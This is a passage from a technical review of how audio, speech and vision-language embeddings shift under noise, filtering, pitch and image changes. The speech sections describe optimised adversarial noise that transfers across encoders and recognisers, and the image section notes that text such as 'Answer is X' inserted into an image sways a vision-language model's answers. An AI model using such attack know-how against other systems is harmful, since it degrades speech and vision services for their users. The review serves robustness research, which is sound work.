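- recognising the main instrument
- separating singing from its accompaniment
- reconstructing the original spectrogram from the embedding (a network trained to do this is called an autoencoder).

For comparison, Kim and colleagues used an encoder that involves no learning. It was based on mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which describe the broad shape of a sound's spectrum at each moment using a formula designed to reflect human hearing. They took 24 coefficients, how fast each was changing, and how fast that rate was changing. The mean and standard deviation of these 72 quantities over an excerpt formed an embedding of 144 numbers.

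They then altered the excerpts in five ways:

| Change | Full range | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Up to 12 semitones higher or lower | 25 cents |
| Tempo | 30% to 150% of the original | 2% |
| Pink noise | SNR of −15 to 30 dB | 30 dB |
| Noise recorded in a bar | SNR of −15 to 30 dB | 30 dB |
| MP3 compression | 8 to 320 kilobits per second | 192 kilobits per second |

Pink noise has more energy at low frequencies than white noise. For MP3, the range includes milder settings than 192 kilobits per second. Some of the software also changed the volume, so the researchers matched the average loudness of each altered excerpt to that of the original.

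#### Two kinds of consistency

The main measure, within-space consistency, is the share of excerpts x for which the altered version τ(x) stays closest to its own original:

‖φ(τ(x)) − φ(x)‖ < ‖φ(τ(x)) − φ(x′)‖ for every other excerpt x′.

Suppose an encoder gives each excerpt a single number, and three songs have the embeddings 0, 4 and 20. After a pitch shift, they move to 1, 1.5 and 26. The first song is still closest to its own original. The second is 2.5 from its own original but only 1.5 from the first song's, so it counts as an error. The third moves furthest, by 6, but counts as correct because its own original is still the closest. Two of the three songs are correct, so the consistency is 2/3.

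Between-space consistency compares distances between embeddings with distances between the sounds themselves. Kim and colleagues measured it in two ways. The first is the share of excerpts for which the nearest-neighbour test has the same result in both spaces. If all three altered songs are closest to their originals in the audio space, but only two are in the embedding space, the results match for two of the three. This score can be misleading for severe changes, because the results also match perfectly when noise is so loud that every excerpt fails the test in both spaces.

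The second is a rank correlation. It sorts all the other excerpts by their distance from the altered one, once by sound and once by embedding, and compares the two orders. It is 1 if the orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated.

#### Results over the full range

The table gives estimated averages over all the changes, from barely noticeable to extreme. Both columns use Euclidean distance between embeddings.

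| Encoder | Within-space consistency | Rank correlation with audio distances |
|---|---|---|
| MFCC baseline | 0.741 | 0.881 |
| Tagging | 0.671 | 0.08 |
| Instrument recognition | 0.539 | 0.184 |
| Voice separation | 0.331 | 0.181 |
| Autoencoder | 0.17 | 0.209 |

The values in the first column are often far from 1, but they cover changes as large as a full octave and noise 30 times as powerful as the music, so they are weak evidence about imperceptible changes.

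The tagging encoder and the autoencoder make the fairest comparison because both used the same 71,512 training clips and 1,000 test excerpts. The gap between 0.671 and 0.17 should therefore come mostly from the training task. The instrument encoder had only 6,705 clips in total and the separation encoder 150 songs, so smaller datasets may explain part of their lower scores. The number of test excerpts also affects the measure, because a wrong excerpt is more likely to be closest when there are more of them.

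An autoencoder should be sensitive to small changes, because it has to record the noise in a spectrogram to reproduce it, while a tagger can discard the noise. When the researchers plotted the autoencoder's embeddings in two dimensions, the embeddings clustered by kind of change, even for the smallest changes. The embedding seems to have recorded both the song and how it had been processed. This suits the autoencoder's task, but it would be a problem for a search engine that used the same embedding to match songs.

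#### Whether the comparison favours MFCCs

The audio distances also come from MFCCs. Kim and colleagues compared sequences of these coefficients, in one case after stretching the sequences in time to line them up. The baseline's rank correlation of 0.881 therefore mostly measures how well a summary of MFCCs matches other MFCC data, so a high value is almost guaranteed. The trained encoders may score lower partly because they keep information about melody or rhythm that MFCCs largely miss.

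We can also learn little about perturbations from the rank correlations, because the researchers obtained very similar values from the original excerpts alone. The tagging encoder's correlation of 0.08 mostly reflects how tagging rearranges all music, perhaps by putting two rock songs close together even if their spectra differ.

Within-space consistency doesn't have this problem, because it uses only distances between embeddings. The baseline's lead over the tagging encoder, 0.741 to 0.671, therefore doesn't come from the audio distance. The agreement score also avoids the problem for the smallest changes, because the audio distances put nearly every slightly altered excerpt closest to its original, as any sensible measure of audio similarity would. Agreement then depends on whether the embedding does the same.

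The baseline may also have a different kind of advantage, because MFCCs describe only the broad shape of the spectrum, which a small pitch shift hardly changes, and averaging over two seconds hides small differences in timing. This stability comes with worse task performance. Averaged over tasks and changes, heads on the trained encoders scored 0.84 standard deviations above the mean for their task, while heads on MFCCs scored 0.52 below it.

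#### Results for the smallest changes

For the smallest changes, the MFCC baseline and the encoders for tagging and instruments had median consistencies close to 1. The voice separation encoder and the autoencoder were much less consistent. Most encoders were least consistent under pitch shifts of 25 cents, while the autoencoder had low consistency under every kind of change.

All four cases used the same architecture, so sensitivity to faint ordinary changes depends on what the network learned to do and is not an unavoidable result of using a neural network. Embeddings can still move when consistency is near 1. In a set of 1,000 excerpts, an embedding can move nearly half the distance to its closest neighbour, in any direction, and still pass the test.

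Task performance also fell with these changes, most noticeably for pitch shifts. The size of the drop depended more on the kind of change for voice separation than for the other tasks. The tagging and instrument systems lost accuracy despite their high consistency, possibly because some excerpts were already near a decision boundary and crossed it.

Performance can also improve while consistency falls. As the bar noise got louder, the autoencoder reconstructed its input more accurately. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because the noise is simpler than music and so easier to reproduce.

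### Filters, volume and rooms

*A Study on Robustness to Perturbations for Representations of Environmental Sound* (Srivastava, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested two general-purpose audio encoders, OpenL3 and YAMNet, on recordings of city noise such as traffic and construction. OpenL3 learned by matching sounds to video, and YAMNet classifies everyday sounds. The researchers simulated the effects of different microphones and locations by removing high or low frequencies, raising the volume by 3 to 30 dB, and adding reverberation.

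Most of these changes are easy to hear. A filter that removes everything above 400 Hz makes a recording sound as if it came through a wall. The study therefore tests whether encoders are insensitive to changes that people notice but disregard when they identify a sound.

Srivastava and colleagues compared three measures of displacement. The first was the average cosine distance between each original and its altered version. The second compared the clusters formed by repeatedly merging the closest embeddings. The third was the Fréchet distance between the whole collection of originals and the whole collection of altered versions.

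These measures can give conflicting results even in simple cases. If a filter shifts every embedding by the same amount in the same direction, the clusters stay the same, but a head trained on clean recordings could fail completely because its decision boundaries do not move with the embeddings.

YAMNet's embeddings moved further than OpenL3's by the first two measures. OpenL3's accuracy fell more steeply as the changes became more severe, but even its lowest accuracy was higher than YAMNet's. YAMNet had grouped sounds of the same class poorly before any change, so even a slight change could rearrange its clusters. Neither how far the embeddings moved nor how much accuracy fell was enough to show which encoder was more useful.

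Both encoders were more robust to changes in volume and reverberation than to filtering. OpenL3 was surprisingly sensitive to the loss of high frequencies. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that this comes from its training. Heavily compressed videos tend to have sound that lacks high frequencies and flaws in the picture, so a network trained to match sound to video can use one to predict the other.

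The comparison is uneven because YAMNet takes sound sampled at 16 kHz, which contains nothing above 8 kHz. Filtering out frequencies above 8 kHz therefore removes more than half of OpenL3's frequency range but almost nothing from YAMNet's input.

*Probing Spatial Structure in Pretrained Audio Representations* (2026) also found that changing the sound source moved the embedding further than changing the room for nearly all the encoders tested. It compared pairs of audio scenes that differed only in properties of the source or only in properties of the room. The embeddings of some of the most informative encoders, such as GRAM-F and EINv2, moved relatively little, while those of weaker encoders, such as SFD and BANC, moved much more, so an embedding can be informative without being highly sensitive.

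The kind of change also matters for music taggers. In *Evaluation of CNN-based Automatic Music Tagging Models*, Won, Ferraro and colleagues (2020) altered pitch by a semitone, changed speed by a factor of about 1.4, reduced the difference in volume between loud and quiet passages, and added white noise. The six models ranked differently depending on the change. Musicnn, for example, performed well when the speed changed but relatively badly when the pitch changed. Won and colleagues measured only the tags, so these differences could come from the encoders or the heads.

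### Finding the original among five million clips

In *Exploring Musical Roots*, Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo (2024) built a search engine to find which songs in a music generator's training data most resemble its output. The engine stores an embedding for each of 5 million three-second clips. They tested it with two encoders by altering a clip and checking whether the search still returned the original. CLAP learned to match sounds with written descriptions, and CLMR learned from music alone.

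This is the nearest-neighbour test that Kim and colleagues used, but with 5,000 times as many clips to confuse with the original. With CLAP, a clip's cosine similarity to its fifth-closest neighbour averaged 0.912, while the median for random pairs was 0.513. A change that lowered a clip's similarity with its original to 0.9 would therefore usually push the original out of the five closest clips, even though the two would still be far more alike than a random pair. The exception would be a change that moved the clip into an empty region of the embedding space, as in the image tests by Petrov and Kwiatkowska.

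Both encoders nevertheless coped well with small changes:

- **Pitch.** The search returned the original in the vast majority of cases after shifts of up to three semitones, but much less often after shifts of an octave.
- **Speed.** It usually succeeded when the clip was up to 5% faster or slower, and often failed beyond 10%.
- **White noise.** It succeeded consistently only when the noise was at least 18 dB quieter than the music.

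Barnett and colleagues describe white noise at this level as barely perceptible, but Hoedt and colleagues suggest as a guide that perturbations at an SNR below 20 dB are usually obvious. If that guide is right, the search began to fail only at noise levels that listeners would notice.

CLMR was more robust than CLAP to everything except large changes in speed. This may be because its developers trained it to match altered copies of the same song, and the alterations included noise and pitch shifts but not changes in speed.

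A listening test compared the similarity scores with people's judgments. In each trial, participants heard a clip and chose which of two others sounded more like it. When one of the two came from the group with the highest similarity scores, participants chose it 97.4% of the time for CLAP and 93.2% for CLMR. This supports using the embeddings to compare songs. Because all the clips were unaltered, the test doesn't show whether listeners could hear the alterations, or whether an altered clip's similarity score still matches what people hear.

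### How an embedding moves as an effect gets stronger

*Investigating the Sensitivity of Pre-trained Audio Embeddings to Common Effects* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the path an embedding takes as an effect gradually gets stronger, whereas most of these studies treat each level of a change separately. It tests three encoders (OpenL3, CLAP and the sound classifier PANNs) on 6,705 three-second excerpts covering 11 instruments.

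The experiments varied the volume, the cutoff of a filter that removes high frequencies, the size of a simulated room, and the number of bits used to store each sample. Using fewer bits, called bitcrushing, adds rounding errors that get about 6 dB louder with each bit removed.

An effect that always moved embeddings in the same direction would be easy to correct. Deng and colleagues looked for such a direction by finding the weighted sum of the embedding's numbers that best tracked the strength of the effect. The table gives the squared rank correlation between this sum and the strength, averaged over instruments. A value of 1 means the sum puts all the strengths in the right order.

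| Encoder | High-frequency filter | Reverberation | Bitcrushing | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenL3 | 0.994 | 0.938 | 0.983 | 0.965 |
| PANNs | 0.926 | 0.891 | 0.696 | 0.979 |
| CLAP | 0.993 | 0.981 | 0.987 | 0.996 |

All three embeddings evidently contain a fairly precise record of how strong most effects are. But the same effect can still move different songs' embeddings in different directions. Suppose reverberation moves one song's embedding by (1, 5, 0) and another's by (1, 0, −5). The first number rises by the same amount in both cases, so it tracks the reverberation perfectly. Yet most of the movement is in the other two numbers, so deleting the first would shorten each displacement by only about 2%.

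Real embeddings behaved much like this. When the researchers calculated the best direction for each excerpt separately, the results varied so much that no small set of directions could account for the movement.

For every excerpt, they also found a direction that ordered all the effect strengths correctly. They take this as evidence that the embedding moves steadily along some direction as the effect grows. This evidence is weak, because the embeddings have at least 512 dimensions and bitcrushing, for example, had at most 12 levels. With so many dimensions, there is almost always a direction that puts a dozen points in the right order, even if the points are random.

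The gentlest bitcrushing is the closest this study comes to an imperceptible change. With PANNs, all versions of an excerpt stored with about 10 bits or more had nearly the same embedding, which also explains the low correlation of 0.696. With CLAP, the path was broken into separate pieces. The two encoders have almost the same architecture, so the difference probably comes from training. However, the CLAP result comes from a two-dimensional map drawn with UMAP, which is designed to keep close neighbours together but can distort larger distances, so a gap on the map doesn't show how far the embedding moved.

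On the same kind of map, an original sometimes lay apart from all its reverberant versions, including the one with the smallest room. This may mean the embedding jumps as soon as any reverberation is added. But the smallest room doesn't necessarily make a tiny change to the sound, because room size and the amount of reverberation in the mix are usually separate settings.

*Exploring How Audio Effects Alter Emotion with Foundation Models* (2025) describes similar maps for effects that musicians use deliberately. CLAP's embeddings shifted substantially as delay, chorus and distortion increased, and the size of the shift varied greatly between encoders.

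Deng and colleagues also tested whether the movement affects a head by training simple instrument classifiers on embeddings of clean recordings and testing them on altered ones, and the reverse. Accuracy usually fell further as the effect got stronger. Removing the directions they had found hardly helped. The probability that a classifier ranks a recording with the right instrument above one without it typically changed by 0.01 or less, and sometimes fell.

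## Speech experiments comparing random and optimised noise

Many speech systems first turn a recording into tokens, so speech researchers usually measure instability by counting how many tokens change. Most of their tests use random noise or other ordinary changes to the recording. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared random noise with optimised noise of the same energy.

### From sound to tokens

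A speech tokenizer has two parts. An encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a vector, and a quantiser replaces that vector with a token from a fixed list. *Augmentation Invariant Discrete Representation for Generative Spoken Language Modeling* (Gat, Kreuk and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual design at the time. The encoder is a network such as HuBERT, which learned from recordings without transcripts and outputs a vector about every 20 milliseconds. Developers build the quantiser by using the k-means algorithm to sort many such vectors into a chosen number of clusters, for example 500. The quantiser then gives each new vector the number of the cluster with the closest centre.

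Newer tokenizers often use other designs. In the S3 tokenizer, CosyVoice2 and GLM-4-Voice, the quantiser is inside a speech recogniser and is trained to help produce correct transcripts. Codecs such as X-Codec and Mimi also have to reproduce the original sound, so they use several lists of tokens, called codebooks. For each moment, the first codebook gives a rough approximation, and each later one describes the remaining error.

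A speech language model processes and generates these tokens much as a text model processes and generates pieces of words, which lets developers adapt an existing text model to speech. But the model receives only the tokens, so it can't use the recording to correct errors in them.

Unstable tokens also make speech harder for a language model to learn. If a word takes four tokens and background noise can switch each one between two alternatives, the model has to learn that 16 different strings mean the same word. Wagner, Thallinger and colleagues (2026), in *Content is What Remains*, trained identical language models on tokens from different encoders and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens at each step. Perplexity was 2.78 for HuBERT and 1.95 for a version of HuBERT trained to give the same words the same tokens. Part of the gap may arise because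 the second encoder also repeats tokens more often, and repeats are easy to predict.

Even without added noise, a codec can give the same segment of audio different tokens in different contexts, because the tokens depend partly on the surrounding sound. According to *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens* (2024), this inconsistency causes language models trained on the tokens to leave out or repeat parts of the speech they generate.

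### Counting changed tokens

Gat and colleagues proposed unit edit distance as a measure of this instability. Their version merges repeated tokens before comparing the strings:

| | Original tokens | After merging repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 11 11 11 21 32 32 32 21 | 10 11 21 32 21 |
| Noisy | 10 10 11 11 21 32 32 40 21 | 10 11 21 32 40 21 |

Inserting token 40 turns the clean merged string into the noisy one. That is one edit to a string of five tokens, or 20%. Token 11 also started slightly later in the noisy version, but merging removes this difference. Without merging, the two strings would differ by two replacements in nine tokens, or 22%.

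Papers also divide the distance by different lengths. Gat and colleagues' formula uses the number of time steps in the recording. There are nine here, which would make the distance 11%. *Frontend Token Enhancement for Token-Based Speech Recognition* (Ashihara, Horiguchi and colleagues, 2026) divides by the length of the merged string. Comparisons within a study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

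The early tests used audible changes. With noise at an SNR of 5 to 15 dB, Gat and colleagues measured distances of 30% for HuBERT with 50 clusters and 36% with 500. Changing the speed by up to 20% gave distances of 40% to 51%, and shifting the pitch by up to four semitones gave 44% to 59%. The distance rose with the number of clusters for every change and encoder they tested. This makes sense because dividing the same space into more clusters puts more vectors near a boundary.

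With 1,000 clusters, Ashihara and colleagues found distances of 64% to 66% for WavLM, an encoder similar to HuBERT. They used CHiME-4, a collection of speech with background noise from places such as buses and cafés.

### Tests with fainter noise

Song and colleagues added quieter noise to recordings from FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud in 102 languages. They used everyday sounds and three kinds of random noise, and also tested bitcrushing, which rounds each sound sample to fewer bits. The table gives unit edit distances in percent for some of the tokenizers they tested. The average includes another set of everyday sounds, also at 16 dB.

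| Tokenizer | Gaussian noise, 25 dB | Pink noise, 22 dB | Brown noise, 16 dB | Bitcrushing, 10 bits | Everyday sounds, 16 dB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, 500 clusters | 26.42 | 20.38 | 18.82 | 18.02 | 18.48 | 20.22 |
| S3, 25 tokens per second | 35.40 | 27.09 | 25.45 | 20.64 | 23.88 | 26.17 |
| S3, 50 tokens per second | 46.05 | 35.90 | 33.46 | 27.20 | 27.70 | 33.09 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 42.44 | 32.12 | 30.22 | 25.53 | 27.67 | 31.10 |
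| CosyVoice2 | 54.67 | 42.57 | 39.96 | 30.87 | 31.76 | 38.66 |
| X-Codec, one codebook | 53.54 | 43.85 | 40.17 | 36.95 | 27.82 | 38.52 |
| X-Codec, eight codebooks | 84.46 | 77.31 | 76.49 | 68.47 | 59.89 | 71.48 |

Most of this noise was probably audible, although Song and colleagues describe noise of this kind as imperceptible. At 16 dB, the everyday sounds had 1/40 of the speech's power, so listeners would clearly hear them but could still understand every word. Brown noise was probably less obvious than its SNR suggests, because it is concentrated at low frequencies, where hearing is less sensitive. The pink and Gaussian noise would each sound like a faint hiss.

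Bitcrushing, which rounded each audio sample to one of 1,024 levels (10 bits), came closest to being imperceptible. If the speech averages 5% of the maximum amplitude, the rounding error is about 39 dB quieter than the speech. The error would be more noticeable in quieter recordings. Yet bitcrushing changed about a fifth of the tokens for the steadier S3 version, nearly a third for CosyVoice2 and two thirds for X-Codec with eight codebooks.

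The SNR was a poor predictor of how many tokens would change. The Gaussian noise had about an eighth of the power of the everyday sounds, but it changed more tokens for every tokenizer in the table. One likely reason is that Gaussian noise covers the high frequencies, where speech is often faint and a little noise makes a large relative difference. Another is that some everyday sounds, such as a dog's bark, are brief and leave much of the sentence untouched.

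A high distance isn't always a fault. X-Codec's average distance rose from 38.52% with one codebook to 53.92% with three and 71.48% with eight. If these figures are averages over the codebooks, the last five must have changed by about 82% on average. But those codebooks record fine detail, and a codec has to record noise to reproduce it. Song and colleagues also consider noise invariance less meaningful for tokenizers designed mainly to reproduce sound.

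CosyVoice2's figure may also overstate how far its representation moved. The model's quantiser rounds eight numbers to three levels each, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 possible tokens. Tokens that differ in only one number can describe nearly the same sound. *Finite Scalar Quantization Enables Redundant and Transmission-Robust Neural Audio Compression* (2025) reports that separately trained encoders with this type of quantiser often gave the same speech very different tokens, but the decoded recordings still sounded similar.

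Wagner and colleagues found that HuBERT's tokens differed by about 23% when different people read the same sentence, so a faint hiss may alter the tokens about as much as a change of speaker does. The comparison is rough, because they used 200 clusters and different recordings. Their figure also seems low compared with the 53% that Gat and colleagues measured for pitch shifts with the same number of clusters.

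#### Noise at 40 to 45 dB

In October 2026, An and colleagues tested four tokenizers with much quieter noise, at an SNR of 40 or 45 dB. Many listeners would probably not notice this noise at a normal volume. They also changed the volume of the recordings by 5 or 10 dB and shifted the pitch. The tests used 1,000 recordings in all.

CosyVoice2 changed least under every condition. The other three tokenizers, BiCodec, DualCodec and TaDiCodec, aim to reproduce the sound. TaDiCodec's distance was close to 100% under what An and colleagues call strong perturbations, but they don't say whether these include the noise. A 10 dB volume change is easy to hear, so this result is weak evidence of sensitivity to imperceptible changes.

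CosyVoice2 did well in An and colleagues' tests but was the least stable of the recogniser-based tokenizers that Song and colleagues tested. These results are compatible because the two studies compared it with different groups of tokenizers. An and colleagues included only one tokenizer trained for speech recognition, and they present their result as a hypothesis for further testing.

### Why some tokenizers change more than others

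The training task may matter for speech encoders as it did for the music encoders that Kim and colleagues tested, where the autoencoder was much less consistent than the tagger. The best test of this is in *STAB* (2024), where Vashishth, Singh and colleagues compared three versions of a Google speech encoder on recordings with Gaussian noise at 10 dB. They scored the similarity between clean and noisy token strings by counting the short runs of tokens the strings shared, with identical strings scoring 100.

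The original version scored 67.2. A version also trained on speech recognition scored 72.5, although it had a different quantiser, which could explain the improvement. The score fell to 57.0 when the developers added a third training task, reconstructing the spectrogram. The last two versions were otherwise identical, so the reconstruction task probably caused the drop.

Training for speech recognition isn't enough to make tokens stable, however. HuBERT learned without transcripts, but its average distance of 20.22% was lower than that of any recogniser-based tokenizer in the table. It had only 500 possible tokens, while the recogniser-based tokenizers had between 4,096 and 16,384. The number of possible tokens doesn't determine stability on its own, since GLM-4-Voice had the most and was still more stable than CosyVoice2.

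The position of the quantiser matters too. Song and colleagues tried three positions in their own tokenizer. Moving the quantiser from layer 8 to layer 24 reduced the edit distance under Gaussian noise from 22.05% to 13.65%. But the accuracy of a system that used the tokens to recognise emotions fell from 66.9% to 59.5%, apparently because the deeper layers had discarded some of the tone of voice along with the noise.

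Token rate may also affect stability. The S3 tokenizer was more stable at 25 tokens per second than at 50, perhaps because each token covers more sound and brief errors average out.

### Equal energy, different directions

Zhang and colleagues optimised noise to move the representations of several encoders at once, including HuBERT, Whisper and the S3 tokenizer. This noise changed 99.88% of the S3 tokens, compared with 56.12% for Gaussian noise of the same energy.

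The optimised noise changed almost every token. With 4,096 possible tokens, two unrelated recordings would also match in very few positions, so the noisy string was probably little closer to the clean one than a different sentence's string would be.

The 56.12% that Zhang and colleagues reported for Gaussian noise is higher than the 35.40% in the tests by Song and colleagues, but the two numbers measure different things. Zhang and colleagues compared the strings position by position, without allowing for insertions or deletions, and used noise several times as powerful.

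The two kinds of noise had the same energy, so the gap between their results must come from the direction of the noise. The size of the noise also matters, since Gaussian noise alone changed more than half of the tokens.

"Direction" here covers everything about the noise except its total energy, including its mix of frequencies. The optimised noise could have done more damage because more of its energy was at frequencies that matter for speech. To test this, Zhang and colleagues also shifted the optimised noise in time, which kept its frequencies and energy the same but meant it no longer lined up with the same speech sounds.

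The results for this control cover transcripts instead of tokens. The word error rate of a recogniser based on HuBERT was 192.84% with the optimised noise, 13.92% with the shifted noise and 9.83% with Gaussian noise. The mix of frequencies therefore explains little of the damage, and the noise has to match the particular speech at each moment.

Optimised noise was more harmful than full-strength Gaussian noise even at half the amplitude, and so a quarter of the energy. It produced a word error rate of 59.05%, about six times the Gaussian rate.

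### Where the displacement grows

Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between HuBERT's representations of clean and perturbed speech at each layer. It fell from 0.881 at the input embedding to 0.079 at the last layer. In Whisper, the early layers' representations changed little, and the similarity was still 0.854 at the last layer.

A similarity that high can hide a large change if all of an encoder's vectors share a large component. Suppose every vector is the sum of (3, 0, 0) and a perpendicular part of length 1 that represents the words. Two vectors with unrelated word parts, such as (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), still have a similarity of 0.9. Zhang and colleagues don't report Whisper's similarity for unrelated recordings, so we can't tell whether a shared component explains its score.

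For the S3 tokenizer, they measured the change at three stages:

| Stage | Size of the change relative to the original | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 0.154 | 0.68 |
| Spectrogram | 0.771 | 0.64 |
| Encoder output | 1.520 | −0.25 |

The relative size of the change grew almost tenfold from the waveform to the encoder's output. It grew fivefold when a fixed formula converted the waveform to a spectrogram, before the sound reached the neural network. The encoder then only doubled it. The factor of five also depends on how the software scales the spectrogram, so it is not very meaningful by itself.

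The direction changed mostly inside the encoder. The clean and perturbed spectrograms still had a similarity of 0.64, but the encoder's output for the perturbed speech pointed slightly away from its output for the clean speech. After quantisation, 99.7% of the tokens differed.

Zhang and colleagues made these stage-by-stage measurements only with optimised noise, so the table doesn't show at which stage optimised and Gaussian noise begin to differ. Gaussian noise of the same energy might also grow about fivefold in the spectrogram, and the difference might appear only in the encoder.

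### Directions shared by several encoders

The account by Ilyas and colleagues would predict that separately trained encoders rely on similar fragile features. If so, the encoders should be sensitive to some of the same directions. Zhang and colleagues looked for these shared directions in 30 recordings. For each recording, they computed every encoder's gradient, scaled the gradients to the same length and found the single direction that best summarised them.

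Noise along this shared direction produced a word error rate of 155.02% in the HuBERT recogniser, close to the 191.64% for the full attack. Noise made from the remainder after removing the shared part produced only 26.38%, so most of the damage to HuBERT came from the shared direction. But HuBERT's own gradient had helped define that direction, so this experiment doesn't test it on an encoder that played no part in defining it. Zhang and colleagues note that the importance of the shared part depends on which model they test.

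The better evidence comes from seven speech recognisers that were not used to compute the noise. On English recordings of a single speaker, these systems had word error rates of 2% to 4% with clean speech and 2% to 7% with Gaussian noise. With optimised noise, the rates were 20% to 64%, even though the Gaussian noise was slightly louder. The optimised noise clearly affected these systems too, but word error rates measure mistakes in transcripts, so they don't show how far each system's representation moved.

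Several things could explain why it carried over:

- **Similar inputs.** Zhang and colleagues point out that many speech encoders start from the same kind of spectrogram. This can't be the whole explanation, because HuBERT works directly from the waveform.
- **Similar training.** Any encoder that represents speech has to detect vowels, consonants and the transitions between them, so different encoders may come to depend on the same details.
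- **Common ancestry.** Some systems start from the weights of an existing encoder. Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, has an encoder that started from Whisper's weights. Its word error rate rose from 3% to 97%.

The optimisation itself probably helped too, because noise that has to disrupt several encoders at once can't depend on the peculiarities of one. In the image experiments by Silva and colleagues, perturbations computed from a single CLIP model rarely worked on other CLIP models.

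### How audible the optimised noise was

The noise in the main experiments by Zhang and colleagues had an average SNR of 16 to 18 dB. Noise at that level is usually obvious, according to the guide that Hoedt and colleagues suggest for music. Zhang and colleagues compare it to the noise in a typical café or street.

Twenty listeners rated just four sentences with optimised noise added. Out of 5, they gave the speech 3.01 for audio quality, 4.32 for how clear the words were and 3.87 for how much the voice still sounded like the same person. They could evidently still follow speech that several recognisers got badly wrong, but they also heard the noise. The test didn't include Gaussian noise, so we don't know which kind sounds worse at the same energy.

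The speech tests with the quietest changes, bitcrushing and noise at 40 to 45 dB, did not use optimisation. The optimised noise would have to be reduced to about 1/15 of its amplitude to reach 40 dB. Noise optimised for that limit might still change many tokens, because it would concentrate its energy where the encoder is most sensitive, but the equal-energy experiment doesn't show how many.

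## Studies that measure the representation and the output together

A study can show how often a representation moves while the output stays the same only if it measures both on the same inputs. Few studies do this, and even fewer use changes that people can't perceive.

### What a study needs to record

Separate averages for the representation and the output don't show whether both changed in the same recordings. Suppose noise changes 10% of a tokenizer's tokens on average and leaves 90% of the transcripts unchanged. The noise may have changed a few tokens in every recording while leaving most transcripts intact. It may instead have changed every token in a tenth of the recordings, made their correct transcripts wrong, and left the other recordings unaffected. In that case, no recording's representation changed without its transcript changing too.

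A convincing study would record three things for each input:

- how far the representation moved, compared with a yardstick such as the usual distance between unrelated inputs
- the output's label before and after the change, and the score behind the label
- evidence that people could not perceive the change, ideally from a test with viewers or listeners.

The score matters because the margin can shrink without changing the label. For a system that chooses between several answers, the margin is the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the next most likely answer. If the margin falls from 3 to 0.1, the chosen answer drops from about 20 times as likely as the next to about 1.1 times as likely, and another slight change to the input could flip the label. If the margin stays at 3, the displacement made little difference to that head.

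### Why training can leave a representation unstable

Song and colleagues blame unstable speech tokens on a training penalty that depends only on the final transcript:

loss(h(φ(x)), y),

where y is the correct transcript. It never compares φ(x) with φ(x + δ). Adding noisy recordings to the training data only partly solves this, because the penalty still compares each transcript with the correct one, not the noisy tokens with the clean ones.

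Song and colleagues trained several versions of their own tokenizer, which provides a test of this explanation. They measured token changes under Gaussian noise and word error rates on clean recordings.

| Training | Tokens changed | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean recordings only | 30.77% | 2.19% |
| Clean and noisy recordings | 24.80% | 2.03% |
| The same, with a penalty when clean and noisy versions disagree | 12.93% | 2.03% |

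The extra penalty halved the token changes but left the word error rate the same. On a harder set of recordings, the penalty lowered it only from 4.88% to 4.68%, so transcripts from the less stable tokenizer were almost as accurate as those from the stable one.

A similar gap appears in text. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) describes a training method that made the embeddings of BERT, a language encoder, move less when synonyms replaced words. The average distance fell from 4.38 to 1.01, while accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell by less than one percentage point. If the training made every embedding smaller, that could explain part of the drop in distance.

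Song and colleagues counted token changes on noisy recordings from one collection and word errors on clean recordings from another, so their tokenizer results don't show that any noisy recording kept its transcript while its tokens changed.

Combining results from different models is even riskier. When Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise, more than half of the S3 tokens changed, while a recogniser based on HuBERT still recognised nine in ten words correctly. That recogniser does not use S3 tokens, so its transcripts do not show whether the changed tokens still encoded the words. A study would need transcripts from a recogniser that reads the changed tokens to show that.

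### Questions about images

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct joint measurement. The study tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and most of its results are for Qwen3-VL-2B. Each of four runs used 3,500 images with multiple-choice questions and about 24 altered versions of each image. The researchers took the embedding from the model's last layer, so the encoder φ is almost the entire model and the head h is only the final step that scores words.

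| Change to the image | Answers changed | Displacement, as a share of the average distance between unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Padded or cropped | 6.5% | 4.6% |
| Rescaled | 7.9% | 4.8% |
| Rotated | 12.2% | 8.8% |
| Text added, such as "Answer is X" | 19.2% | 77.7% |

With added text, the embedding moved on average more than three quarters of the distance that is normal for an unrelated image, but the answer stayed the same four times out of five. This average includes the cases where the answer changed, but they probably don't account for most of it. Even if the embedding moved 200% of the normal distance in those cases, it would still have moved about 49% on average in the others.

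This is good evidence that a representation can move a long way while the answer stays the same, but not that an imperceptible change can cause such a move, because anyone would notice the added text. The model also seems to have processed the text as an instruction, since random letters changed only 6.4% of the answers and an empty box changed only 4.3%.

The displacement figures come from an embedding that averages the model's internal states over the words it writes, so the embedding can move when the model merely phrases an answer differently. Wani and colleagues therefore rely more on embeddings taken just before the model starts writing. With an open-ended question, the average cosine similarity of these embeddings to the original was 0.866 for added text and 0.989 for shifts. Added text still moved the embedding more than shifts did, but the difference was smaller than in the displacement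 figures.

The subtler changes produced almost the opposite pattern. Shifting an image moved the embedding very little but still changed 6.2% of the answers. For 37.6% of the images, at least one altered version changed the answer. If the changed answers had been spread at random over all the images, about 86% of the images would have had at least one, so a minority of images must account for most of the changes. These images probably had small margins before they were altered.

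More capable models were not more stable. Qwen3-VL-4B was more accurate than the 2B version (65.4% against 61.7%), but added text changed 27.0% of the 4B model's answers. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, leading models when they were released, often failed after shifts of a few pixels or harmless rewording of the question. Studies therefore have to check whether a model's answers are stable.

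### Chest X-rays

In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) tested four encoders for chest X-rays. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a small head to detect 14 diseases. They measured the head's performance by AUROC, the probability that it scores an image with the disease higher than one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

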